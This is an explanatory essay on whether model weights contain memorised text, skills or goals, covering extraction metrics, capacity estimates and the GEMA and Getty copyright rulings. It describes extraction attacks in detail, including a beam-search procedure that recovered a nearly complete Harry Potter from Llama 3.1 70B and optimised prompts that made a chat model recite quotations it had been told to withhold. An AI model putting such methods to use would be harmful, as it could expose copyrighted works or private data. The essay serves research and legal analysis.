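# In What Sense Do Neural Network Weights Contain Facts, Skills or Goals?

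## What weights are and what it could mean for them to contain something

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or a label for the picture. The function's behavior depends on numbers, often billions of them, called weights or parameters. Training sets these numbers, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. A published trained network is essentially a file of weights and a short program for running it.

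People nonetheless speak of such files as containers. Plaintiffs say that a model contains newspaper articles, regulators ask whether it contains personal data, and researchers write about the knowledge, abilities or hidden goals inside it. Lawyers on both sides of copyright cases cite Nicholas Carlini's work on extracting training data from models. In *What my privacy papers (don't) have to say about copyright*, Carlini (2025) wrote that somewhere "inside" the model it "knows" some of its training examples, then explained that he put both words in scare quotes because strictly there is no inside and no knowing. He still regards it as plain fact that models sometimes output their training data verbatim.

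### How a language model turns a prompt into probabilities

Most of these disputes concern language models. To run one, a program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. At each of the network's layers, it multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed operation and passes the output to the next layer. The temporary numbers produced along the way are called activations. They depend on the prompt, while the weights are the same for every prompt. After the last layer, the program has a score for each token in the model's vocabulary, which it converts into a probability.

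A sampling procedure separate from the network then picks the next token from these probabilities (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*). The program appends that token to the prompt and runs the whole computation again.

Franceschelli, Cevenini and Musolesi (2024), in *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression*, tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a sentence the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1957 to show that a sentence can be grammatical and make no sense. After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 0.2, and "red" and "blue" 0.003 each. The next tokens, "ideas", "sleep" and "fur" (the start of "furiously"), got 0.91, 0.96 and 0.99. If tokens are sampled in proportion to their probabilities, the model has about a one in six chance of continuing from "Colorless" through "fur". Nothing in the words' meanings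 makes that continuation likely, so the probabilities almost certainly come from copies of the sentence in the training data. The model file contains weights that yield high probabilities for the later words given the first, but it doesn't contain the sentence as text.

Training is the process that produces such weights. It starts from random ones. The program takes a batch of text X, computes the network's prediction for each token from the tokens before it, and adds up a loss L, the sum of −log P over all the tokens, where P is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A token with probability 0.2 adds about 1.6 to the loss; one with 0.91 adds only 0.09. The program then shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

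W ← W − (α / |X|) · ∇L(X, W)

W stands for all the weights together, |X| for the number of samples in the batch and α for the size of the step. ∇L is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. The program repeats this step many times. The same formula applies to learning English grammar and to learning a particular telephone number, since either lowers the loss.

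The first and longest stage of training yields a base model, which only predicts text. Developers usually then fine-tune it, which means training it further on much less data, for example to make it follow instructions or behave as an assistant. Ordinary fine-tuning applies the same kind of update to the same weights, so it can alter what the base model learned. A finding about a base model therefore may not hold for the product that a company builds from it. Carlini makes this point about his own earlier measurements of base models.

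### Records, rules and dispositions

The plainest way for a file to contain something is to hold a record of it. The bytes of a JPEG occupy their own stretch of the disk, an index points to that stretch, and a standard procedure turns the bytes back into the picture with no further help from the user. Some machine-learning models are records in this sense. Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright*, mention the nearest-neighbour algorithm, which keeps its training examples as its parameters and labels a new case by looking up the closest old one. In a neural network, by contrast, one weight can contribute to the output for many different inputs, and Cooper and Grimmelmann stress that there is no index and no general way to find where in the weights a given item is stored.

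A formula contains its results differently. Someone who has the formula for the area of a circle has, in a sense, the area of every circle, though nobody wrote those areas down. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of asking for 2 to the power of 100. A model that gives the correct 31-digit answer may have stored the digits from its training data, or it may work them out by multiplying, and one correct answer isn't enough to tell which.

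A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers call such a property a disposition, a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object seems to need no actual behaviour to have one. McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999) separates the disposition (fragility) from its manifestation (shattering), the circumstances (a blow), and its causal basis, the properties of the glass that bring the shattering about. An older version of the Stanford entry names irregular atomic structure as the basis for a glass vase. In a language model, the manifestation is a piece of output, the circumstances are the prompt and sampling settings, and the basis is the weights. A disposition to write rude replies need not consist in a store of rude replies, just as a vase's fragility does not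 consist in a broken vase inside it.

Calling something a disposition leaves open how the weights produce it. A model might be disposed to recite the multiplication table because it stores the table or because it calculates each product.

### A line and a list of random digits

The difference between a record and a rule is easy to see in a model with two weights, y = ax + b. Training it on 1,000 points from the line y = 2x + 1 gives a = 2 and b = 1, and the model then returns the right y for every x in the training set. It returns 15 for x = 7 whether or not 7 was in that set. A different 1,000 points from the same line would have led to the same two weights, so nobody can tell from the weights which x values were used in training.

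Suppose a model has to fit a list instead of a line, where x runs from 1 to 1,000 and each y is a random digit from 0 to 9. No rule connects y to x, so a model that gets every digit right has to hold the digits in some form. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any n values, where d is the number of coordinates in each input. For this list, that is 2,001 weights. Their construction adds up n terms of the form w · max(x − b, 0), each of which stays at zero until x passes its threshold b. If the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, only the first term counts at x = 1 and only the first two count at x = 2, so one can solve for the values of w one at a time. If the list begins 7, 3, 8, the first three values of w are 14, −36 and 54.

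None of those three weights is a 7, a 3 or an 8, yet at x = 3 the sum is 14 × 2.5 − 36 × 1.5 + 54 × 0.5 = 8. Feeding in the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 returns the entire list without an error. The model is useless between those points. At x = 2.5, for example, it returns −8.

Morris and colleagues turn this contrast into a definition. Let X be the training data, G the process that generated the data and M the trained model, and write H for uncertainty measured in bits. What they call unintended memorisation is

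H(X | G) − H(X | G, M)

or how much less uncertain about the data a person who already knows the generating process becomes on getting the model as well. For the line this is zero, because someone who knows the rule learns nothing more about the points from the weights 2 and 1. For the random digits it is about 3,322 bits, which is 1,000 digits at 3.32 bits each.

A large network can learn a general rule or store a record of its training examples, and its size does not determine which. Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on 50,000 small photographs, once with the true labels and once with labels drawn at random from the ten classes. Both versions got every training label right. On new photographs, the version trained on true labels scored about 86 per cent and the other scored 9.8 per cent, no better than guessing. A perfect score on the training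 data is therefore consistent with a rule, a record or a mixture, and a network that scores 100 per cent on its training photographs and 86 per cent on new ones probably holds a mixture. It is still a puzzle why networks that could memorise all their training data generalise so well on natural data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) returns to this question.

Random strings have no rule to learn, so they can also be used to measure how much a language model can store. Morris and colleagues found about 3.6 bits per weight. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, found 0.5 to 1 bit, probably partly because they counted a 100-bit string only if the model predicted at least 90 per cent of it correctly. The amount stored also depends on repetition. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an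 estimate of 2 bits per weight when training presents each fact 1,000 times, and 1 bit when it presents each fact 100 times.

Llama 3 70B's developers trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens, or some 255 trillion bits of text at the 17 bits per token that Franceschelli and colleagues count. Its 70 billion weights, at 16 bits each, take up about 1.1 trillion bits, so the text is roughly 230 times larger. If the figure of 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured in small models also holds for this one, its weights can store a record of about 250 billion bits, a thousandth of the size of the training text. Text compresses well, so the true share could be several times higher, but the model cannot be a record of everything in its training data. Still, 250 billion bits is enough for some 60,000 novels at half a megabyte of plain text each, if the weights held nothing else.

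### Three criteria

Reading the weights directly reveals little about what they contain. Cooper and Grimmelmann observe that a printout would fill a fair-sized library, and that no one could see a picture in it, however closely they looked. A young field analyses weights as data, but *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) notes that the numbers also reflect the network's design and the course of its training. In practice, people infer what the weights contain from other evidence.

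By the extraction criterion, a model contains something if a person can get it to output that thing without supplying it. Cooper and Grimmelmann illustrate the need for this condition with a model that merely returns its prompt. It will produce any newspaper article that a user types in, but it has memorised none of them. When the output goes well beyond what was in the prompt, the rest has to come from the weights, either as a record or through a rule. The list of random digits passes this test. Failure to extract something is weaker evidence that the model doesn't contain it. Haviv and colleagues give the example of an encrypted PDF to which nobody has the key. It has as much information in it as the readable version, though they doubt that it should count as a copy.

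By the probing criterion, a model contains something if a simple classifier, called a probe, can be trained to predict it from the model's activations. Activations are the numbers the model computes while processing an input. Nguyen and colleagues ran 1,000 random bit strings through a one-layer model, recorded activations at 25 positions, and trained classifiers to identify the string from them. Classifiers using activations from the attention heads, one component of the network, were right more than 80 per cent of the time. But the strings were new to the model, so the weights could not have held their identity beforehand. That information came from the input, and the weights processed it in a way that left it easy to recover. A probe therefore measures activations, and a claim about the weights needs further argument.

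Under the behavioural criterion, a model contains something if it acts accordingly across a stated range of conditions. Extraction also uses the model's outputs, but it compares an output with one particular item, whereas this criterion requires a pattern over many situations. It suits things that have no text to match, such as a skill or a goal. Philosophers have long treated some mental states this way. *Dispositions* (Mumford, 1998) gives the example of belief, where to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. A tester who applies the criterion infers a disposition from the model's conduct, and then infers that the weights are the basis of that disposition. The verdict can depend heavily on which conditions are tested. The two-weight model doubles a number and adds one for any x. The model of the random digits is right at 1,000 points but useless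 between them, which a tester who tried only those points would never notice.

### Who needs an answer

A court in a copyright case may have to decide whether the file of weights is itself a copy of a song or a novel, apart from anything users do with it. A privacy regulator has to decide whether the same file is personal data. Carlini warns against using the evidence for one question to answer the other. He looks for data such as card numbers and medical histories, and he prompts as an attacker would, to find the worst case, while a copyright lawyer cares about poems and paintings. A company asked to delete someone's data needs to know whether erasing the training documents is enough and, if not, what would count as removing the data from the weights. Anyone who has to say whether a model is safe needs to know whether an ability or goal that never appeared in testing is absent, or is present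 but not displayed, as a glass can be fragile even if nobody has dropped it.

All of them use the word "contain" for text, personal data, facts, skills and goals. In what sense do weights contain each of these, and what would show that they do not?

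## Memorised text and the extraction test

Text is the easiest of these things to look for, because a tester can compare a model's output with the original word by word. In a definition meant for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann write that a model has memorised a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from the model an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of that piece.

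The words "that particular piece" distinguish memorisation from ordinary learning. When researchers typed the name "Ann Graham Lotz" into the image generator Stable Diffusion, it returned a slightly grainy version of one photograph from its training data, which counts as memorisation. A user also got DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, to draw Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in Telford. The character is recognisable, but this isn't memorisation because no earlier picture shows that scene.

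Cooper and Grimmelmann use *reconstruction* for getting a copy out of the model by any means, including ones nobody has devised yet. They call it *regurgitation* if the model generates the copy in response to a prompt, as when someone asks for a summary of the news and receives four paragraphs of an old article. They call it *extraction* if the user was trying to get the copy, for example by pasting in the start of the article to get the rest.

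Memorisation is a property of the weights, so a company that filters its chatbot's output can prevent regurgitation without changing what the model has memorised. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, where Google holds a scan of every page but permanently withholds one page in ten from users. Under their definition, no number of failed prompts proves that a passage is absent, because another method might still reconstruct it.

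### From a yes-or-no test to a probability

The most common test in research is called discoverable extraction. A researcher takes a passage from the training data, often 100 tokens long, and prompts the model with the first 50 (the prefix). The passage counts as extractable if the model continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix). Researchers usually use greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step and so produces the same output each time.

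Greedy decoding can miss memorised text that a model would produce in ordinary use. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B, an open-weight model. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix. At the next position the right token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding chose a different one, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. Sampling instead from the 40 most probable tokens at each step gave the model a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix.

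They therefore replace the single yes or no with a probability. The probability q of the whole suffix is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The chance of missing the suffix in one attempt is 1 − q, and the chance of missing it in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. A passage is extractable with n attempts and probability p if

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ ≥ p, or equivalently n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

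A researcher can calculate q without drawing samples by feeding the model the complete passage once and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the actual tokens.

The product falls quickly. For a 50-token suffix in which every token has the same probability, the results are:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the whole suffix | Samples needed for an even chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
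| 0.99 | 60.5% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.7% | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.52% | 134 |
| 0.8 | 0.0014% | about 48,600 |

Whether the passage in the 0.9 row counts as being in the model depends on the test. Greedy decoding reproduces it every time, since a token with probability 0.9 is always the most probable one. Someone who samples ten times has only a 5% chance of seeing it. The passage counts as extracted if the threshold for the whole suffix is 0.1%, but not if it is 1%. The weights determine how likely the model is to produce the passage under given sampling settings, but whether that is likely enough to count depends on a threshold that somebody chose. Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might accept easy extraction of stock phrases but not of card numbers, because a thief can try one number after another until one works.

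The number of passages counted as memorised also depends on how exact the copy has to be. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia. They extracted 61 passages (0.61%) when they used greedy decoding and required an exact match. The count rose to 142 (1.42%) when they included any passage whose exact suffix had a probability of at least 0.1%, and to 257 (2.57%) when they also allowed up to five token edits.

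Some of the edits are trivial. Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly as printed, because it put a space after a dash. With that one edit allowed, the probability was 78%. Under an exact-match rule, the model would not count as containing this passage, which is implausible.

### Whether the prompt supplies the text

All of these tests give the model a prompt, and a sceptic can say that the text comes from the prompt. Cooper and Grimmelmann recount how the economist Tyler Cowen used a similar argument to mock the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI. He suggested that if you measured a toothpick from exactly the right point in exactly the right unit, converted the length to binary and translated it into English, you could find that day's lead article, so the toothpick company would be infringing too.

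Cowen is right that any file "contains" any text, given a suitable decoder. Suppose a file begins with the digits 4, 1, 7 and someone wants 2, 9, 0. The decoder can add 8, 8 and 3 to the digits in turn and keep only the last digit of each sum. A longer list of additions would turn the same file into a novel written in digits. But the list has to be as long as the novel, and nobody can write it without already having the novel. Any other file would work as well with a different list. Cooper and Grimmelmann make the same reply about the toothpick, that whatever comes out was already in the instructions.

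The remedy is to limit what the user supplies. In discoverable extraction, the prompt is the 50 tokens that come first in the original, so the tester can't choose them to encode the next 50. This rules out requests to repeat a text and decoders like the list of additions, but not suffixes that anyone could guess. Morris and colleagues mention a request to repeat the word "cat" a thousand times, which produces a long output but isn't evidence of memorisation. If a prefix ends partway through such a list, the model could likewise continue it without having memorised it.

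Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, let the tester use any prompt but charge for its length. Their adversarial compression ratio for a text y is

ACR = (number of tokens in y) / (number of tokens in the shortest prompt that makes the model output y)

If a 5-token prompt produces a 20-token sentence, the ratio of output length to prompt length is 4. Under this test, a text counts as memorised when the ratio is above 1, on the reasoning that whatever the prompt is too short to hold must come from the weights. Nobody can check every possible prompt, so a program searches for a short one that works. It starts with five random tokens and changes them step by step to make the target text more probable. If it succeeds, it tries again with one token fewer, and if it fails, with five more.

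The search can find text that simpler tests miss. Schwarzschild and colleagues told a chat model, Llama 2 7B, not to give famous quotations. It refused an ordinary request for a quotation, but a short string of optimised tokens still made it recite the text. They concede that a prompt such as "count from 1 to 1000" gets a very high ratio without memorised text. They set such cases aside because they care mainly about creative works.

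A more serious problem, reported in July 2026, is that a text can pass the compression test when the model can't have memorised it. The hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take" passes the test, and Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) reproduced that result with Llama 2 13B in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They then got the same model to output a remark of similar length, which also passes the test, even though the basketball player Jalen Brunson made it during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training ended.

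The likely reason is that tokens are a poor measure of how much information a prompt supplies. The early Llama models have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each freely chosen token can carry up to 15 bits. A six-token prompt can therefore carry 90 bits, which is enough to single out one 20-token sentence if the model predicts English well enough that each token takes only 4.5 bits to specify. So an optimised prompt can be shorter than its target and still supply everything that distinguishes the target from other English sentences. The compression test alone therefore doesn't show that the Gretzky line is in the weights, though it may well be.

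### Whether the model would have produced it anyway

Brunson's remark points to a better question: would the model produce this text if it had never trained on it? Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned that question into a measure. Write A for the training procedure, D for a training set that includes the text y, D′ for one that leaves it out, and S for a score of how well a model does on y. The counterfactual memorisation of y is

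mem(y) = average of S(A(D), y) − average of S(A(D′), y)

with the averages taken over many training sets and training runs. Suppose that models predict 98% of the tokens in a standard software licence whether or not a given copy of it was in their training data. The score for that copy is zero. If they predict every digit of a telephone number after training on it and a tenth of them otherwise, the score is 0.9.

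The measure suits its original purpose of filtering out familiar phrases and public knowledge, but it gives odd results for famous books. Leaving one copy of a novel out of the training data changes little if a hundred other copies remain, so the score stays near zero even for a model that can recite the novel. Testing whether the recitation depends on the novel at all would require removing every copy and every long quotation. The measure is also expensive because it requires training many models, and Schwarzschild and colleagues call it impractical for legal use.

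Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab found an approximation that takes less computation. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a checkpoint from before the model was trained on a given text can stand in for a model that was never trained on it. When the researchers gave Pythia 6.9B the start of a list of medical abbreviations, it continued with the exact wording of a passage that occurs only once in its training data. An earlier checkpoint, which had not yet been trained on the passage, produced the same words. The passage gives the standard names of enzymes in a standard format, so a model trained on enough medical text can work out the rest. The later model had memorised the passage by the test of discoverable extraction, even though it could produce the passage without a record of it.

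In a controlled experiment, the researchers also trained two copies of one checkpoint further on almost identical data, except that one copy's data repeatedly included an inserted sequence. The model learned to recite sequences only after a fair number of repetitions. Later checkpoints, which had a better command of language, memorised more, and they memorised ordinary sequences more easily than the same tokens in shuffled order. This suggests that the model uses its general knowledge of English even when it recites. In the opening sentence of *Harry Potter*, which ends "thank you very much", the researchers found that "thank" depended on the name "Dursley" in the prompt, while "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". A model that recites a sentence may store the surprising words and fill in the predictable ones by rule.

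Comparison with unseen text can also help separate memorisation from good guessing across a large sample. Cooper and colleagues (2026) took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. They prompted the 32-billion-weight model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked the next 10. It got all 10 right for 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than good guessing. When they checked the next 50 tokens instead, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage that was in the training data after all. An exact 50-token match is therefore strong evidence of memorisation, while a 10-token match is weak evidence.

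### Harry Potter and Sandman Slim

An author who wants to know about one book learns little from averages over random passages. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) therefore measured whole books one at a time in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They took 200 titles from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several companies have used for training. They drew 100 at random and picked the others to include popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta. They then tested 14 models with downloadable weights on these books.

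For each book, they took the first 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and computed the probability of the next 50. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated this to the end of the book, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. Their measure, coverage, is the share of the book's characters that fall inside at least one 50-token suffix whose probability reaches a chosen threshold. Because the passages overlap heavily, most characters fall inside many suffixes, and only one of those has to reach the threshold for the character to count.

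The table gives coverage for the first *Harry Potter* novel and Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*. Kadrey is one of the authors suing Meta.

| Model | Book | Threshold 1% | Threshold 10% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
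| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

The developers of all three models trained them on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data doesn't show whether a model has memorised it. The share of *Harry Potter* that counts as memorised in Llama 3.1 70B ranges from less than half to nearly all, depending on the threshold. For *Sandman Slim*, the share is less than 0.4% at every threshold. In most of the models, the results for most of the 200 books are similar to those for *Sandman Slim*.

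Prompt length also matters. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* at the 0.1% threshold was about 12.5% with 50-token prompts and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. To test whether long enough prompts would make any book look memorised, Cooper and colleagues' book study ran the same procedure on novels published after the models' training. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage came close to the threshold, even with 800-token prompts. The longer prompts for *Beloved* therefore seem to have brought out text that was already in the weights.

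The sliding-window test requires the tester to have the book, because half of the text goes in as prompts and a reader without a copy wouldn't know which of a thousand outputs was right. Cooper and colleagues therefore tried to recover *Harry Potter* from Llama 3.1 70B with almost no input. They prompted the model with "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first sentence, and had it continue 50 tokens at a time, feeding its output back as the next prompt. They used beam search, which follows several likely continuations at once and keeps the most probable. The model tended to stop at the ends of chapters, so the program inserted the next chapter heading there. This produced a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and other formatting.

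The objection that the prompt supplies the text doesn't apply here, because a few words and some chapter numbers can't encode a novel, and the procedure involved no search for a prompt that could. Llama 3.1 70B contains *Harry Potter* by both the extraction criterion and Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition. The book is an extreme case among those tested. A later study, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), found near-verbatim book text in the output of commercial chatbots too.

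The 0.1% threshold in the book study is cautious, and the 2026 study of first principles replaces it with one based on unseen text. For each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data, Cooper and colleagues chose a book by the same author published after training. They removed quotations from older works, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in Suzanne Collins's *Sunrise on the Reaping*. The highest probability the model gave any remaining 50-token suffix became the threshold for the older book. For *The Da Vinci Code* this threshold was 10⁻²¹, or an average probability of about 0.38 per token. Passages above it cover 68.5% of the novel.

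Very little of that text would ever appear in use. Generating a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which at a thousand a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per passage, coverage falls to 12.3%. Cooper and colleagues call the whole 68.5% memorised and reserve "extractably memorised" for the part that someone could realistically extract. The larger figure is good evidence that training on the book left a trace. But to pick out a passage with probability 10⁻²¹ from all the alternatives, a person would have to supply about 70 bits of information, most obviously from the book itself. It is doubtful that such a passage meets Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition, which requires that someone could reconstruct a copy from the model.

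### Why most training text cannot be in the weights

The low averages are expected because the weights have room for only a small fraction of the training text. Morris and colleagues arrived at the estimate of about 3.6 bits per weight by training small language models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. They enlarged the training set until the total amount memorised stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra bits went unused.

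A similar experiment in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits per weight, while *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the range at 2 to 4, based on earlier work. At any of these values, large models have room for only a small fraction of their training tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B could store 250 billion bits, or 0.017 bits per training token. Storing a token takes 0.15 bits even if the model could already predict it with probability 0.9, and an average token of English takes more. If the average is 3 bits, the weights have room for about one training token in 180, or one in 800 at 0.8 bits per weight. Both figures overestimate the room for memorised text, because the weights also have to hold grammar, facts and whatever else the model has learned.

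This limit applies to the training data as a whole. A model can still memorise a particular book, because a single novel takes up very little of the capacity. Llama 3.1 70B has memorised only about 0.6% of passages from Books3 on average, but nearly all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary web text after carefully removing duplicates. As the training set grew, the share of training passages they could extract fell until it matched the share for unseen passages, and they concluded that all the remaining extraction came from generalisation. Cooper and colleagues object in the 2026 study that the supposedly unseen text can contain near-duplicates of training passages, and that the failure of one extraction procedure doesn't show that another would fail. The two sets of findings may still be compatible, because Morris and colleagues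 had removed the repetition that the Stanford experiments found necessary for memorisation, whereas the web is full of quotations from popular novels. In the book study, the passages of *Beloved* that the largest models all memorised were famous ones that many websites reproduce.

Repetition on the web can't fully explain memorisation, however. Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1%, against 3.9% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. The three models are about the same size, so the difference probably comes from their training data and how often their developers repeated it.

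## When copyright law treats a model as a copy

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court I ruled that two of OpenAI's language models contained copies of the lyrics to nine German songs. A week earlier the High Court in London had ruled that Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, was not a copy of any of the photographs in the picture agency Getty Images's lawsuit. The legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2026) treats the rulings as different answers to the same question, whether a trained model is a reproduction of copyrighted works.

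If the weights are a copy of a song, every download of the file makes another copy, even if nobody ever asks the model for the song. But if only an output can be a copy, a company can avoid liability by filtering what its chatbot produces. The question also matters because copyright is national. A European court often has no jurisdiction over copying done during training in the United States, but the finished file can be distributed in Europe. Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not tie the training to the UK, according to SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case*. Its remaining copyright claim was about the weights.

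### Nine song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over nine well-known songs. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Anyone who asks the model for the lyrics in a simple prompt gets them, or a substantial part of them.
2. Chance cannot explain the match.
3. The lyrics are therefore fixed in the weights.
4. Fixing a work in any form is reproducing it, which only the rightholder may do or permit.

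The court accepted every step of this argument. Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025), drawing on the court's press release, reports that fixing the lyrics in the model is already a reproduction and that their appearance in outputs is a further infringement.

The simple prompts could not have supplied the lyrics, because a request for the words of a named song is far too short to encode several verses. The court also relied on the prompts' simplicity in rejecting OpenAI's argument that users were responsible for what they asked the chatbot to generate. It held OpenAI responsible because the company had chosen the training data and built the models that memorised it.

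The court ruled out chance because of the length and complexity of the lyrics. Suppose, generously, that a model that had never trained on a song could guess each word correctly half the time, given the words before it. Its chance of getting a 100-word verse right would be about one in 10³⁰.

Besides luck, another rival explanation is that the model worked the text out from general knowledge, as a checkpoint of Pythia did when it completed a list of enzyme abbreviations before it had trained on the passage. Copyright law largely avoids this problem, because EU law protects a text only so far as it is the author's own intellectual creation, the result of choices the author could have made differently. General rules are worst at predicting those choices, and a standard list of enzymes contains hardly any. Any model could guess that a German pop song will rhyme *Herz* (heart) with *Schmerz*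 (pain), because so many do, but it won't guess four verses that way.

It is harder to conclude from the output that the lyrics are fixed in the model itself. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular training text and only reflect what they have learned from the data as a whole. The court did not decide how memorisation works inside the network, and held that it made no difference if the lyrics existed there only as probability values. A work counts as reproduced even if people can perceive it only with technical aids, as with any digital file.

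Leaving the mechanism open seems reasonable. If a model is given a song title and outputs several verses of original text, and the prompt, chance and general knowledge of German can't explain the result, then the information that determines those verses must come from the weights, which are the same for every user. This inference doesn't require knowing which weights are involved. It does require ruling out the alternatives, which was much easier for the court with whole lyrics than it would have been with single lines.

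Article 2 of the EU's 2001 copyright directive covers reproduction "by any means and in any form, in whole or in part". In the *Infopaq* case of 2009, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an extract of eleven words can count as reproduction in part if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. That is much shorter than the 50-token passages researchers usually rely on. When Cooper and colleagues checked only ten tokens, about a quarter of the apparent extractions were no better than good guessing. So an extract can be long enough to infringe copyright but too short to show that it came from the weights.

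The finding that OpenAI's model had memorised lyrics made the model a copy and also took away an exception that might have excused the copying. EU law lets people copy works to which they have lawful access for text and data mining, unless the owner has opted out. The directive describes mining as automated analysis meant to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. According to Osborne Clarke's headline, this exception does not help in training language models. *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), by the think tank Open Future, reads the judgment more narrowly and concludes that the exception does cover training, provided the training doesn't lead to memorisation. This reading fits the court's reasoning better, since the court objected that a model which permanently memorises lyrics has gone beyond analysing them. The directive also lets miners keep their copies only for as long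 as the mining requires, whereas a memorised lyric lasts as long as the weights do.

Critics mostly attack the court's inference that the lyrics are fixed in the model. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* objects that the court took curated examples from GPT-4o as revealing the true nature of AI training, and regurgitated outputs as proof that the model holds lyrics much as a digital library does. The objection to curated examples is fair against any general conclusion about training, but it has little force against the finding about these nine songs. GEMA picked them because the model was likely to reproduce them, but showing that they are in the model requires evidence only about those nine.

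### What Getty argued

Getty's claim explains the apparent contradiction in the English case. UK law forbids a business to import an "infringing copy", which includes an article whose making in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026), Getty argued that making Stable Diffusion's weights in the UK would have infringed copyright in its photographs. Getty did not argue that the weights stored its pictures. Its argument depends on how Stability made the weights, and would apply even if they held no trace of any photograph.

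Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights could in principle be an infringing copy (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But in paragraphs 599 and 600 of her judgment she held that an infringing copy must be a copy, and that Stable Diffusion's weights were not one because they had never stored or reproduced Getty's works. She distinguished an earlier case in which a games console's memory chip was an infringing copy only while it held part of a game.

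She had little evidence to the contrary. According to SCL, Getty began with a claim about outputs from specific prompts and dropped it after Stability blocked those prompts. Blocking prompts does not change the weights, so it would not have answered a claim that the model had memorised the photographs, but Getty never made that claim. Getty also abandoned its claim about training, so late that the judge insisted on recording the fact in an order of January 2026. The order, quoted by CMS, says that Getty fought the claims "to closing submissions" before it gave them up.

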